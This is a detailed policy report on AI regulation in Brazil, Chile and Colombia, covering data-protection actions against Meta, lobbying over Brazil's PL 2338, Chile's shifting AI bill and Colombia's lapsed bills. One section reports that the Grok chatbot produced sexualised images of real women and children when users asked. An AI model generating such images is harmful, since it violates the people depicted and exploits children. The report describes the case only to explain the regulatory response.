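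ANPD gave four reasons. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent but does not cover sensitive data, and people's posts often reveal their religion, health or politics. Meta had also not explained the change clearly, had made objecting needlessly difficult, and would be using children's photos and posts without the safeguards that the LGPD requires.

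Meta asked ANPD to reconsider. ANPD refused on 10 July but gave the company five more working days to show its compliance. A week later Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil, saying it wanted to resolve ANPD's questions first. After negotiations, ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August in return for a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler opt-out form, and wait thirty days after the notices before using the data. People without an account could opt out as well. Meta also had to exclude the data of users under 18 until ANPD reached a final decision.

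ANPD's order to Meta lasted 59 days and was fairly successful. The agency acted within a week of the new policy, without an AI law, and obtained better notice for users, an easier opt-out and protection for children. The fine is unlikely to have swayed Meta, since ignoring the order for all 59 days would have cost about R$3 million. Bad publicity and the prospect of a longer dispute probably mattered more.

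But Meta got most of what it wanted. It could train on adults' public posts without asking for consent, including the posts of people who missed the notice or never filled in the form. ANPD could negotiate only about personal data, because that is all the LGPD covers. It could not demand safety tests of the model or payment for photographers whose pictures Meta used, though PL 2338 would give photographers a right to payment. It is also unclear whether ANPD could examine the most capable models themselves.

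### Grok's sexualised images

Brazilian authorities have also acted over what an AI system produced. Around the turn of 2026, users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of real women and children. In January, ANPD, federal prosecutors and Senacon, the Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat, jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing such images and remove the existing ones. In February, they judged X's response inadequate and ordered it to act.

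Three authorities had to combine their powers because no single law covered the case. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so ANPD could act. Senacon could treat Grok as an unsafe service, and the prosecutors could sue on behalf of the public. Working together made it harder for X to tell each authority that another was responsible.

PL 2338 would have added less than one might expect. Its ban on tools for making child abuse material would not cover a general chatbot like Grok, and it does not ban nudification. Its rules for generative AI would be more useful. They would require developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before a commercial release, and to show regulators the evidence on request. That could have given ANPD grounds to question X before the images spread, if it had enough staff to do so.

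### Narrower bills in the Chamber

While PL 2338 is pending, the Chamber's science and technology committee has approved two smaller bills. It approved the first, the consumer-rights bill, which combines three proposals, on 23 June 2026. TeleSíntese reports that consumers could ask for the criteria behind automated credit decisions and AI-supported diagnoses, subject to trade-secret protection. The right to have data deleted would not cover data that belongs to the credit system. Borrowers' right to human review would go further than in the Senate text.

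The second bill, PL 6706/25, would amend the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of 2014, so that its rules on data protection also apply to data used by AI systems. The committee approved it in August, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). This would change little for personal data, because the LGPD already applies to AI training and ANPD relied on it against Meta. It might still prevent disputes over data that the Marco Civil protects separately, such as connection records and private messages.

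## What do industry and civil society want?

Business groups mostly want a shorter law that leaves the details to each sector's regulators. Digital rights and consumer groups want more bans, a longer high-risk list and more checks before anyone uses an AI system on the public. Lawyers' associations and ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, agree with business on some questions and with the rights groups on others.

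The business side has grown since the Senate began its work. In its *Carta Aberta* of November 2023, the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial (2023) asked senators to slow down. The coalition had thirteen members, including the software association ABES and ALAI, which represents internet companies in Latin America. Six months later, 24 associations from more than ten sectors signed Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024). Producers of seeds, rubber and plant nutrients joined the technology associations in signing Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a letter about copyright.

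Google and Meta resisted the bill under their own names, Brasil de Fato reported in December 2024, but the large platforms also work through associations. ALAI's director, Echeberría, told the Chamber that the association includes companies founded in Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, the United States and China (*Inteligência Artificial*, 2025).

The rights groups include Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the consumer institute Idec, Data Privacy Brasil and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights"), a campaign against facial recognition. They began with an advantage because Bruno Bioni, one of the jurists behind the 2023 text, is a director of Data Privacy Brasil. Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a letter supporting the text in June 2023. Since then these groups have mostly defended it and sought some additions, while business groups have tried to change it.

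### Uses or technology?

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) shares ABES's complaint that the bill regulates the technology instead of its use. Senator Cardoso makes a version of this argument in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, comparing AI to a blade. A hospital needs strict rules for scalpels but not for the scissors that cut labels, and Cardoso argues that a law likewise should not treat all AI in health care as dangerous.

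The 2023 text was open to this criticism because it listed health applications in general as high-risk. Gomes's later drafts narrowed the item to diagnosis and medical procedures that carry a serious risk. Cardoso's argument supports narrowing the list this way but not removing it.

The innovation coalition went further than Cardoso. It wanted central principles, rules written by each sector's regulator, and no risk classes fixed in advance. Its example was ANAC, the civil aviation regulator, which issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023. This is evidence that a specialised agency can produce many rules, but not that any of them deal with AI. The example is also of little use for fields such as hiring, which have no agency.

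The coalition also gave reasons to wait, most of which no longer apply. The EU has finished its AI Act, the G7 countries have agreed on their principles for advanced AI, and the international standards bodies have published the two AI standards the coalition was waiting for. The coalition recommended President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a model, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

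The CNI wants to exempt everything outside the excessive-risk and high-risk classes. It has a better case here, because a duty that applies to every AI system does regulate the technology. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) counted more than 20 obligations for systems outside those classes in Gomes's April 2024 draft. The rights groups reply that people need some protection whatever the risk class. Idec (2024) wanted transparency and explanations for all systems. Someone who loses out because of an AI system's decision can't easily tell which class the system belongs to, and a company may have classified it wrongly.

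ITS Rio proposed a different method, in which regulators would regularly review the uses of AI in their sectors and set risk grades based on evidence of harm. This would avoid guessing in advance, but the evidence would exist only after people had been harmed, or at least tested on.

The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) also said that the law should regulate uses of AI. But it wanted every company that profits from AI to be liable for harm even when not at fault, whatever the risk class, and to be required to carry insurance. Companies would face fewer technical rules under this proposal but would pay whenever their systems caused harm. Business groups are unlikely to see this as a compromise.

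### The cost to small firms

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for a firm of any size. An impact assessment that cost R$50,000 would take 5% of a firm's yearly revenue if it earned R$1 million, and 0.005% if it earned R$1 billion. ITS Rio warned that rules of this kind push successful start-ups to sell themselves to large companies, which can spread the cost.

The size of the cost is much less clear. In August 2025 the CNI presented the Chamber with a list of consequences, including higher costs, the loss of investors and skilled workers, and a weaker industry. The slides for that presentation, Rodrigo Pastl Pontes's *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema PL 2.338/2023* (2025), gave no figures for any of them.

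Other groups did use figures, but none of these measures what the bill would cost a Brazilian company:

- **1.5 percentage points of productivity growth and US$7 trillion.** The innovation coalition presented these as what generative AI could add over ten years to Brazil's productivity and to the world economy. Both come from a Goldman Sachs article about the world economy. The bank's economists estimated how much work generative AI could take over and how far output would rise if firms adopted it widely. To turn this into a cost of regulation, the coalition would have had to show how much adoption the bill would prevent.
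- **4–5% of investment.** ITS Rio took this from the impact assessment that the European Commission published with its 2021 proposal. The Commission forecast that compliance could cost up to 4–5% of what companies invest in high-risk AI. ITS Rio described it as a share of available investment, which makes it sound broader. The forecast also covered European duties that the Brazilian bill leaves out.
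- **None of the top seven countries is in the EU.** The innovation coalition cited a ranking of countries by AI investment, innovation and implementation from the news company Tortoise Media. The EU AI Act was not yet law when the coalition wrote, so the Act cannot have caused Europe's position.

Supporters of the bill reply that it already treats small firms differently. CGI.br points to article 67, which calls for separate criteria for systems offered by very small firms, small firms and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry. But regulators would write those criteria later, so start-ups cannot yet budget for them. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios argued that this uncertainty would hurt start-ups and small companies most. Putting detailed rules for small firms in the law would reduce the problem but make the law longer, which business groups say they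 don't want.

### The length of the high-risk list

Gomes's April 2024 draft replaced the high-risk list with criteria that regulators would use to write their own list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), together with the facial recognition campaign and several criminal justice groups, asked him to restore most of the 2023 list. They argued that people's protection in health, education and work should not wait for a later agreement among regulators. The June draft included the list again.

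Their main example was a medical formula that calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and kept some of them low on transplant waiting lists for years. The case is a good answer to Cardoso's scissors example because such a formula might look like routine arithmetic, and a hospital could easily conclude that it did not meet the "serious risk" condition.

The IAB objected that the health item could classify medical software in a way that contradicts the four risk classes the health regulator, Anvisa, already uses. The IAB proposed linking the AI rule to registration with Anvisa.

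Credit scoring caused a sharper dispute. Idec cited research on credit scores from Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, which used the first three digits of people's postcodes. The researcher Ramon Vilarino found an 83% correlation between the effect of those digits and the share of non-white residents in each area. This is strong evidence that a seemingly neutral fact such as a postcode can stand in for race. It doesn't show how many people were refused loans they would have repaid, and banks can argue that income and past defaults also differ between areas. A duty to test for discrimination would help to answer that question, but the Senate removed it when it left credit scoring off the high-risk list.

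### Facial recognition by police

The campaign against facial recognition was set back more than any other part of the rights movement. The 2023 text let police use live facial recognition in public places only with a judge's permission and only after Congress passed a further law on it. In a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) still thought this too weak and asked for a full ban.

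They also found a contradiction between Brazil's Constitution, which lets police arrest people caught in the act without a judge's order, and the 2023 text, which required prior permission to use the cameras for such arrests. They saw this as another reason for a ban. The Senate instead resolved the contradiction by dropping the requirement for prior permission, along with the requirement for a further law.

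The strongest technical argument against the cameras is that even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when few people in the crowd are wanted. Azevedo and colleagues cite a police trial in Wales in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces at a festival, 20 of them belong to fugitives, and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand. It will produce about 100 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones.

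Defenders of the technology can reply that an alert only tells an officer whom to check, and the bill requires an official to review each match. Twenty fugitives may seem worth 100 brief checks. These arguments hold only if the checks are brief and careful. Coalizão Direitos na Rede describes police violently stopping a mother and son in Bahia because of an error, and notes that the state of Sergipe stopped using its system after a mistaken arrest.

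The coalition also argues that the cameras waste money. It cites Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, whose researchers found that the cost of Bahia's system could have paid for 1,500 ambulances. A full comparison would also need to count the crimes the cameras helped solve.

### Protection of workers

The 2023 text covered workers mainly through its list of high-risk uses, which included task allocation. The November 2024 draft no longer named task allocation. A delivery company could therefore argue that software that assigns orders to riders is not high-risk, even though it largely determines what they earn.

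In 2024 Gomes also added a section on work. The July version's aims included curbing mass dismissals and the extensive replacement of staff by AI, especially without collective bargaining. The IAB praised this as an important innovation but warned that Brazilian law does not define "mass dismissal". It also noted that *demissão*, the word in the draft, strictly means an employee's resignation.

Employers could object that they often cannot separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to falling sales or a reorganisation. An aim without a definition or a penalty would probably change little unless unions used it in negotiations. SEESP, the engineers' union in São Paulo, put more emphasis on practical protections, such as ways to contest unfair decisions and health and safety rules for digital platforms. These would help people who still have a job, who are probably the workers an AI law can help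 most.

### Social media algorithms

The 2023 high-risk list did not include the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media. The April 2024 draft required regulators to consider harm to democracy and to the integrity of information, and gave disinformation and hate speech as examples. In June Gomes added recommendation systems to the high-risk list, and in December the senators removed them.

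High-risk status would have required platforms to meet the same assessment, testing and record-keeping duties as other high-risk systems, but not to delete any post. Even these duties could have been useful, because researchers and regulators know little about how platforms' systems spread political content.

The right objected that regulating how platforms handle disinformation would give the state influence over political speech. A regulator that judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation has to decide, at least roughly, what counts as disinformation. The platform may then hide lawful posts to avoid trouble. The government's later proposal to put a council of ministers at the top of the SIA makes this concern more serious. Lawmakers could have partly addressed it by requiring platforms only to provide data and undergo independent audits, and giving the regulator no say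 over content.

Data Privacy Brasil has since asked the Chamber for measures that don't depend on the high-risk list. It wants labels on AI-altered content, audits aimed at disinformation, and public education in recognising manipulated material. But labels and education wouldn't affect what an algorithm recommends.

The list therefore again affects the platforms as it did in 2023, but they are better off overall because the Senate also limited what regulators can do about online content without a separate law.

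### What each side obtained

The table compares the 2023 text with the Senate text, or with the November 2024 draft where the final wording is uncertain.

| Point | 2023 text | After the Senate's changes | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI | Business |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the list | Banks |
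| Health software | High-risk in general | High-risk only for diagnosis and procedures, if the risk is serious | Business |
| Liability for high-risk AI | Without fault | Existing civil and consumer law | Business |
| Live facial recognition | Needed a further law and a judge's permission | No further law; prior permission only for investigations | Police |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | High-risk | Banned, with an overlapping high-risk item | Rights groups |
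| Autonomous weapons | No rule | Banned, except for national defence | Rights groups |
| Use of protected works in training | No duty to pay | Duty to pay | Artists |

Comparing only the first and latest versions of the bill hides the protections that rights groups regained in between. The April 2024 draft allowed autonomous weapons under human control, exempted most AI based on open standards and removed the separate right to non-discrimination. Idec and Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to the weapons rule in May, and Idec also objected to the other two changes. Later drafts banned the weapons, replaced the exemption with simplified rules and restored the right for all systems. The timing suggests that the objections helped, although other groups may have asked for the same changes.

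The later drafts also met a request from ITS Rio by requiring regulators to promote sandboxes, which the April draft had only allowed them to set up.

Business made most of its gains in November and December 2024, but the bill kept the general risk classes, the compulsory impact assessments and the regulators' power to add high-risk uses. In June, the digital economy association camara-e.net had already acknowledged progress since the 2023 version while asking for more changes (*Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital*, 2024).

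Idec complained that each new version removed more rights while large technology companies grew more supportive, BNamericas reported. That complaint describes the bill's last weeks in the Senate more accurately than the period after April. Coalizão Direitos na Rede still wanted the bill passed. When the Senate voted, Paula Guedes, a member of the coalition, stressed to Brasil de Fato how urgent approval was. The rights groups evidently preferred a weakened law to none, whereas several business groups had asked for more time, so delay hurts the rights groups more.

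### Who spoke in the Chamber

The best evidence on access to the Chamber comes from *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). The researchers followed the special committee's twelve hearings between May and September 2025 for Data Privacy Brasil. The first hearing had no outside speakers, so they analysed the other eleven. They summarised each speech, checked their notes against the official minutes from July onward, and sorted the speakers into four sectors by the organisation each represented.

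| Sector | Share of speakers, as published |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
| Academia and technical community | 15% |

The published shares add up to only 97.4%. They are averages of the percentages for each hearing, and the study's tables give about 17.6% for academia, which brings the total to about 100%. Counting the roughly 70 speakers individually gives similar shares, with the private sector at about a third.

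How the groups are classified affects the shares more than the arithmetic does. Rodrigues and colleagues count the associations of record companies and book publishers as civil society. They put Conexis, which represents telecoms companies, under the private sector in one list and civil society in another. If all three count as private, the private share rises to about 38% and civil society falls to about 15%. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary is uncertain and did not examine whether groups that call themselves civil society really represent it.

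The balance also varied by subject. Companies and their associations supplied two-thirds of the speakers at the hearing on national competitiveness, and civil society and academia supplied none. Officials dominated the hearing on the SIA. Civil society supplied 80% of the speakers at the second hearing on copyright, but these included a music collecting society and the free-market Instituto Millenium, so the figure is a poor measure of how many digital rights groups spoke. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and IBM all sent speakers. Neither Idec nor any trade union appears on the list.

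Rodrigues and colleagues identified six dominant subjects:

- the balance between innovation and regulation
- infrastructure and data centres
- fundamental rights
- copyright
- digital sovereignty, meaning Brazil's dependence on foreign technology
- the governance of AI

They chose these subjects by reading the speeches and did not publish a count, so the list reflects their judgement. It does not include jobs, social media algorithms or police use of facial recognition as separate subjects. Pablo Nunes, a co-author of the study of Bahia's cameras, did speak at the last hearing.

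The paper also identifies ideas that the Senate had barely discussed. One speaker compared an AI model to an engine and a finished product to a car, and proposed separate rules for each. Others suggested public computing facilities for start-ups, ethics committees for AI in health care modelled on those for medical research, and a larger role for state governments, citing Piauí as an example.

The study does not name who made each argument, so it shows which companies attended but not what each one asked for. Its authors worked for an organisation with a position on the bill, and Bioni, one of the organisation's directors, was a speaker. They say the study does not express the organisation's views, but its conclusion restates some of them, including that protecting rights does not hold back innovation. The lists of speakers, which are easy to check against the Chamber's records, are the most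 reliable part of the study.

The regional seminars that followed had a narrower purpose. At the first one, in October 2025, the committee's chair, Canziani, said they would present successful uses of AI in Brazil.

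## How far has Chile's AI bill got?

Chile's AI bill, like Brazil's, has passed one chamber, but the current government wants to rewrite it. President Gabriel Boric's government sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024 (file number Boletín 16.821-19). The deputies passed a much shorter version in the second half of 2025. José Antonio Kast became president in March 2026, and on 4 December his government asked the Senate to replace the whole text.

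### What the 2024 bill proposed

*Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) contains the original bill and the government's reasons for it. The government described its approach as risk-based and similar to Europe's. The bill defines risk as the EU does and sorts uses of AI into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and "no evident risk".

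The seven bans in the unacceptable class cover subliminal manipulation that harms people's health, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, biometric sorting of people by sensitive traits, social scoring, live biometric identification in public places, scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, and inferring emotions in some settings. They include the three EU bans that Brazil's Senate left out. The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public authorities, as in the EU.

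The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces, schools, criminal justice and borders, so it is wider than Europe's. It is also badly drafted, because the bill defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, but the ban uses a different phrase and does not mention biometrics. Software that guesses an employee's mood from her emails might therefore be illegal, whether or not the government intended that.

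The bill defines a high-risk system as one with a significant risk of harming health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights. It leaves the list of these systems to a regulation from the science ministry, after a proposal from a new advisory council of officials, academics, companies and civil society. The same regulation would list limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, which would mainly be subject to transparency rules, as in the EU.

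Article 8 sets seven requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human supervision. They closely follow the EU's. The data governance rule applies only as far as technically possible, and regulators could set easier standards for small firms. An operator whose system does not comply must switch it off, withdraw it or recall it.

Companies would classify their own systems, because the bill doesn't require any authority to do so before sale. If the software firm in Recife sold its CV filter to a supermarket in Santiago, the bill would cover the firm even without a Chilean office, since it applies to foreign developers whose systems produce results used in Chile. Both companies would check whether the ministry's list included hiring. Until the ministry published the list, they would have only the general definition to go by.

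| Point | EU AI Act | Chile's 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | In the law itself | In a later ministry regulation |
| Check before sale | Compulsory conformity assessment | Not among the duties |
| Live biometric identification by police | Listed purposes, with approval from a court or independent authority | Any offence above the pettiest class; no approval required by the bill |
| Serious incidents | Companies must report them | Anyone may report them |
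| General-purpose models | Separate duties | No separate chapter |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 20,000 UTM, about €1.3 million |

The fine in the table, 20,000 UTM, is the maximum in the version now in the Senate, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). The UTM is a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation. In December 2026, 20,000 UTM were worth about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.4 million, roughly a sixth of Brazil's R$50 million. In the EU, a company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine about 2,700 times larger. Such a company would probably worry more about having a product withdrawn than about Chile's fine.

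The police exception is also much wider than Europe's. Police and prosecutors could use live identification to prevent, investigate or punish offences, carry out sentences and deal with threats to public security. Chilean law divides offences into *crímenes*, *simples delitos* and *faltas*, and the exception excludes only *faltas*, the least serious. Other laws could still restrict the cameras, but this ban would restrict shopping centres much more than the police.

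The public would also find it hard to check the exemption for national defence, because the defence ministry would list the exempt systems in a classified resolution. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether a border surveillance system was exempt.

### What the Chamber changed

Deputies had already introduced their own bill in April 2023, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, which would have made companies obtain prior authorisation from a national AI commission. The Chamber merged it with the government's bill and kept the government's approach. The Constitution also required the Chamber to consult the Supreme Court, because the bill affected the powers of the courts, and the Court replied within seven weeks (Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024)).

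The science committee heard more than 35 speakers, and the government amended its own bill five times, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a study from the Universidad Católica in Santiago (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025). The committee had approved the bill by June 2025, according to minutes from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS, *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025*, 2025). The bill had reached the Senate by the time the Universidad Católica study appeared in December.

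By then the bill had shrunk from 32 permanent articles to 18. It kept the four risk classes but dropped the advisory council, so the ministry would have to write any list of high-risk systems without the council. Article 1, which sets out the bill's purpose, originally referred to promoting AI that respects people's rights. The new version adds that the state will promote AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues object that no other article explains how the state will do this.

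The scope may also have narrowed. According to CNN Chile's summary, the law covers foreign companies domiciled in Chile. If that wording is exact, the Recife firm would now be outside the law and only the supermarket would have duties.

### What companies and academics objected to

Companies had several ways to make their case. According to CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), the science ministry ran one working group with industry and others with legislators' advisers and the Senate's experts. An adviser to the minister also presented the bill to members of the Chamber of Commerce, including a large retailer, a pharmacy chain and the post office.

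At the Chamber's hearings, Amazon called the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad and warned that the bill could contradict existing laws. ALAI, the internet companies' association that also lobbied in Brazil, complained about paperwork and about legal uncertainty over the risk classes and civil liability. The liability complaint is unconvincing, because the 2024 bill made companies liable only for damage that was their fault, a milder rule than the one Brazil's jurists had proposed.

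Both businesses and the Transparency Council, a public body that enforces the right to government information, objected to the bill. The Council thought the bill's rules on transparency and explanation were insufficient. It also warned of overlap with existing law and needless restrictions on systems people already use.

Amunátegui and colleagues reject a general AI law. They argue that an AI system's risk depends on where people use it. A chatbot raises questions of consumer law when it answers customers and of medical liability when it assists surgeons. In their view, a framework law for AI makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. They would amend each sector's laws and replace the risk classes with technical standards for building models.

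The electricity comparison is weaker than it is made out to be, since Chile has a general law on electricity services, and many electrical appliances need a safety certificate before sale, wherever they will be used. The chatbot example also supports classifying systems by use, which is what the bill does. The argument about general-purpose models is stronger, because those models fit no single class.

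Chile's sector regulators can act without a general AI law. The consumer agency, Sernac, has issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for AI in investment advice and algorithmic trading. Amunátegui was one of the critics at the hearings, so the study's summary of the debate is partly a summary of his own side's arguments.

The study proposes its strictest rules for the government's own use of AI, because the state is harder to hold responsible than a company. Before a ministry spent money on a system that decides who gets a benefit, it would need an audit report showing that the system had been tested, and anyone could ask to see the report. The study also proposes that people receive understandable reasons for what a public body's AI predicts or recommends about them. This would protect benefit claimants better than a general principle of transparency, but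 it would not help someone rejected by a private employer.

### The data protection agency

The 2024 bill gave enforcement to a data protection agency that did not yet exist. The government justified this by saying that every AI system depends on data. Congress created the agency later that year through Law 21.719, which overhauls Chile's data protection rules along European lines. The law was due to take effect, and the agency to start work, on 1 December 2026.

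Under the AI bill, the agency would investigate breaches, impose fines and handle complaints. Chile's bill avoids the constitutional objection to Brazil's because the president proposed these powers. The practical objection is stronger because, as a speaker at the hearings pointed out, the bill gives the agency broad new duties without a clear increase in its budget. In its first months, the agency would have to enforce a new data law across the whole economy while learning to judge, for example, whether diagnostic software is accurate enough.

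For that reason, some Chilean specialists wanted to get the data law and the new cybersecurity rules working before Congress regulated AI. The Senate's committee on science and the future had similarly said in 2023 that Chile was not ready for a framework law and should first find out which existing rules AI had made inadequate. Waiting would have given the agency time to hire and train people. But it would also have left systems that don't process personal data, such as software that controls a water network, with no AI rules.

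The data law will matter whatever happens to the AI bill. With some exceptions, it lets people object to significant decisions based on automated processing of their data and ask for human intervention. A job applicant rejected automatically by a CV filter could use that right, but she could not use the data law to demand some of what the AI bill would require, such as continuous risk management or technical documentation for the filter.

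### The new government's replacement

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced in August 2026 that the government would replace the text of Boric's AI bill. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she called the bill "incongruous" and criticised its reliance on European law, which focuses on preventing risks and banning uses. The government was looking instead to the United States and Singapore, which it saw as encouraging investment. Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026) reports that in September Lincolao took a delegation that included legislators to Washington to study other countries' standards, with visits to NASA and the White House.

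By October, Lincolao was preparing a more flexible text with no risk categories. She called the choice between innovation and safety a false one and said that a country that only observes is a passenger (Cooperativa.cl, *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*, 2026). Experts cited in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

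The replacement took more than three months, partly because of disagreements within the government. In early November, Cooperativa.cl's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) described technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology firms deduct the full cost of an investment in the year they made it. At a tax rate of 25%, a firm that bought US$100 million of servers would pay US$25 million less tax that year, instead of US$5 million less in each of five years. The total saving is the same, but the treasury would collect the money later.

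The Senate committee, whose members come from both left and right, unanimously approved the bill in general. This means that they accepted the idea of legislating and left the articles for later. They set 4 December as a provisional deadline for amendments. The vote kept the bill moving but was not an endorsement of the European model, since everyone present knew that a replacement was coming.

Lincolao met the deadline. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that lets companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation, puts much of its emphasis on the state, and leaves penalties to sector and general laws. The minister said it enshrines the freedom to innovate.

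The promise of no prior authorisation changes less than it seems to, because Boric's bill did not require it either, only the deputies' 2023 motion. Moving the penalties to other laws matters more. The Chamber's text banned social scoring, so the data agency could fine a company for it. Under the replacement, a regulator would have to find a breach of another law, such as the data law or consumer law. Often it would find one, but a company could also do harm that no existing law covers.

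The replacement leaves tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for Congress to debate. Boric's bill would have allowed statistical analysis of large collections of works, including for AI training, as long as this was not a disguised way of exploiting them. Brazil's Senate chose instead to make developers pay. Kast's finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, had meanwhile tried to put an article on AI and copyright into a broad economic reform. In July he promised a third version, while members of the Chilean Senate's finance committee doubted that the article belonged in the reform (El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026)).

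Legislating on deepfakes has been easier. In July the Chamber gave general approval to a separate bill on the subject, with 128 votes in favour. The bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

If the Senate adopts the government's replacement, the main bill will return to the Chamber. If the deputies reject the Senate's changes, a joint committee of both chambers has to look for a compromise, whereas in Brazil one chamber can decide the final text alone. Chileans elected a new Chamber in November 2025, so many of the deputies who would decide did not vote on the version that the government wants to replace.

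## What are Colombia and Mexico doing?

Colombia and Mexico have made less progress than Brazil and Chile, where a general AI bill has passed one chamber in each country. Colombia's government sent Congress two such bills in 2025, and both lapsed without a vote. In Mexico, lawyers disagree about whether Congress has the power to pass such a law.

### Colombia's national policy

Colombia adopted a national AI policy, CONPES 4144, in February 2025, under President Gustavo Petro. CONPES is the economic and social policy council that approves the government's long-term plans. The policy sets 106 actions for public bodies to carry out by 2030, at a cost of about 479 billion pesos (some US$115 million). The actions cover ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research, skills, risk mitigation, and the adoption of AI by companies and the state.

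A CONPES document directs ministries but creates no duties for companies or rights for individuals. The report on the government's second bill, in Congreso de Colombia's *Gaceta del Congreso Nº 2348* (2025), called the policy a starting point and said Colombia still had no comprehensive legal framework for AI.

Colombia has some binding rules on AI. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection, consumer and competition law, issued instructions in August 2024 on the use of personal data in AI systems. In July 2025 a short law increased the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone. Like Chile's deepfake bill, it dealt with a single harm that hardly anyone defends, which probably made it easier to pass.

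### Two bills that ran out of time

Members of Colombia's Congress had been filing AI bills for years before the science and technology ministries showed them a government draft in March 2025. According to MinTIC y MinCiencias (2025), the draft drew on many of the bills then pending. Ministers filed it on 7 May, and it evidently became PL 442 of 2025 in the Senate.

Colombia's legislative year runs from 20 July to 20 June, and under Article 162 of the Constitution an unfinished bill carries over to the next year only if it has had its first debate, normally in a committee. The government's bill had about six weeks to reach that debate. It got as far as a committee report, Senado de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (2025), and then lapsed.

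The government tried again on 28 July with PL 043 of 2025 in the Senate (324 in the Chamber of Representatives), this time with almost a full year to pass it. Three ministers and about thirty legislators signed the bill, which merged more than thirteen proposals, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* (2026). On 8 September the government asked for urgent treatment, which gives Congress thirty days to decide. But an urgent bill blocks other business only if the president insists, whereas in Brazil the block is automatic after 45 days. The Chamber did not name its rapporteur until 18 November, and the rapporteur's report is dated 4 December, almost two months after the thirty days ended.

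A joint working group of the two chambers met at least three times, and in December Senator Sonia Bernal, who had signed the bill, spoke of consensus. The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote. Revista Raya attributes this to a rule that limits bills to two legislative years, but PL 043 had used only one. The more likely cause is the rule on first debates, under which a single committee vote would have let the bill continue for another year.

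The bill's failure is harder to excuse because the chairs of both committees that had to hold the vote, Alex Flórez and Haiver Rincón, had signed it, as had the Senate rapporteur, Pedro Flórez. Its supporters therefore controlled the schedule, and they probably lacked the votes or had other priorities. Campaigns for the March 2026 congressional election and the presidential election soon afterwards took up much of the time left after the report appeared.

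Industry had also turned against the bill. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports that the technology trade association asked Congress to shelve it. The association argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. If so, few of them would have had any duties when the law took effect. The figures better support the concern that paperwork would deter firms still deciding whether to use AI.

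### What the Colombian bill would have done

The congressional report says openly that the bill's approach adopts the standards of the EU AI Act. The bill has four classes:

| Class | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Seriously harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, live biometric identification by authorities in public places | No general use, with exceptions |
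| High risk | Uses that the AI authority would list, starting from eight fields that include hiring, education, public benefits and policing | Impact assessment, conformity assessment, human supervision |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell users, label the content |
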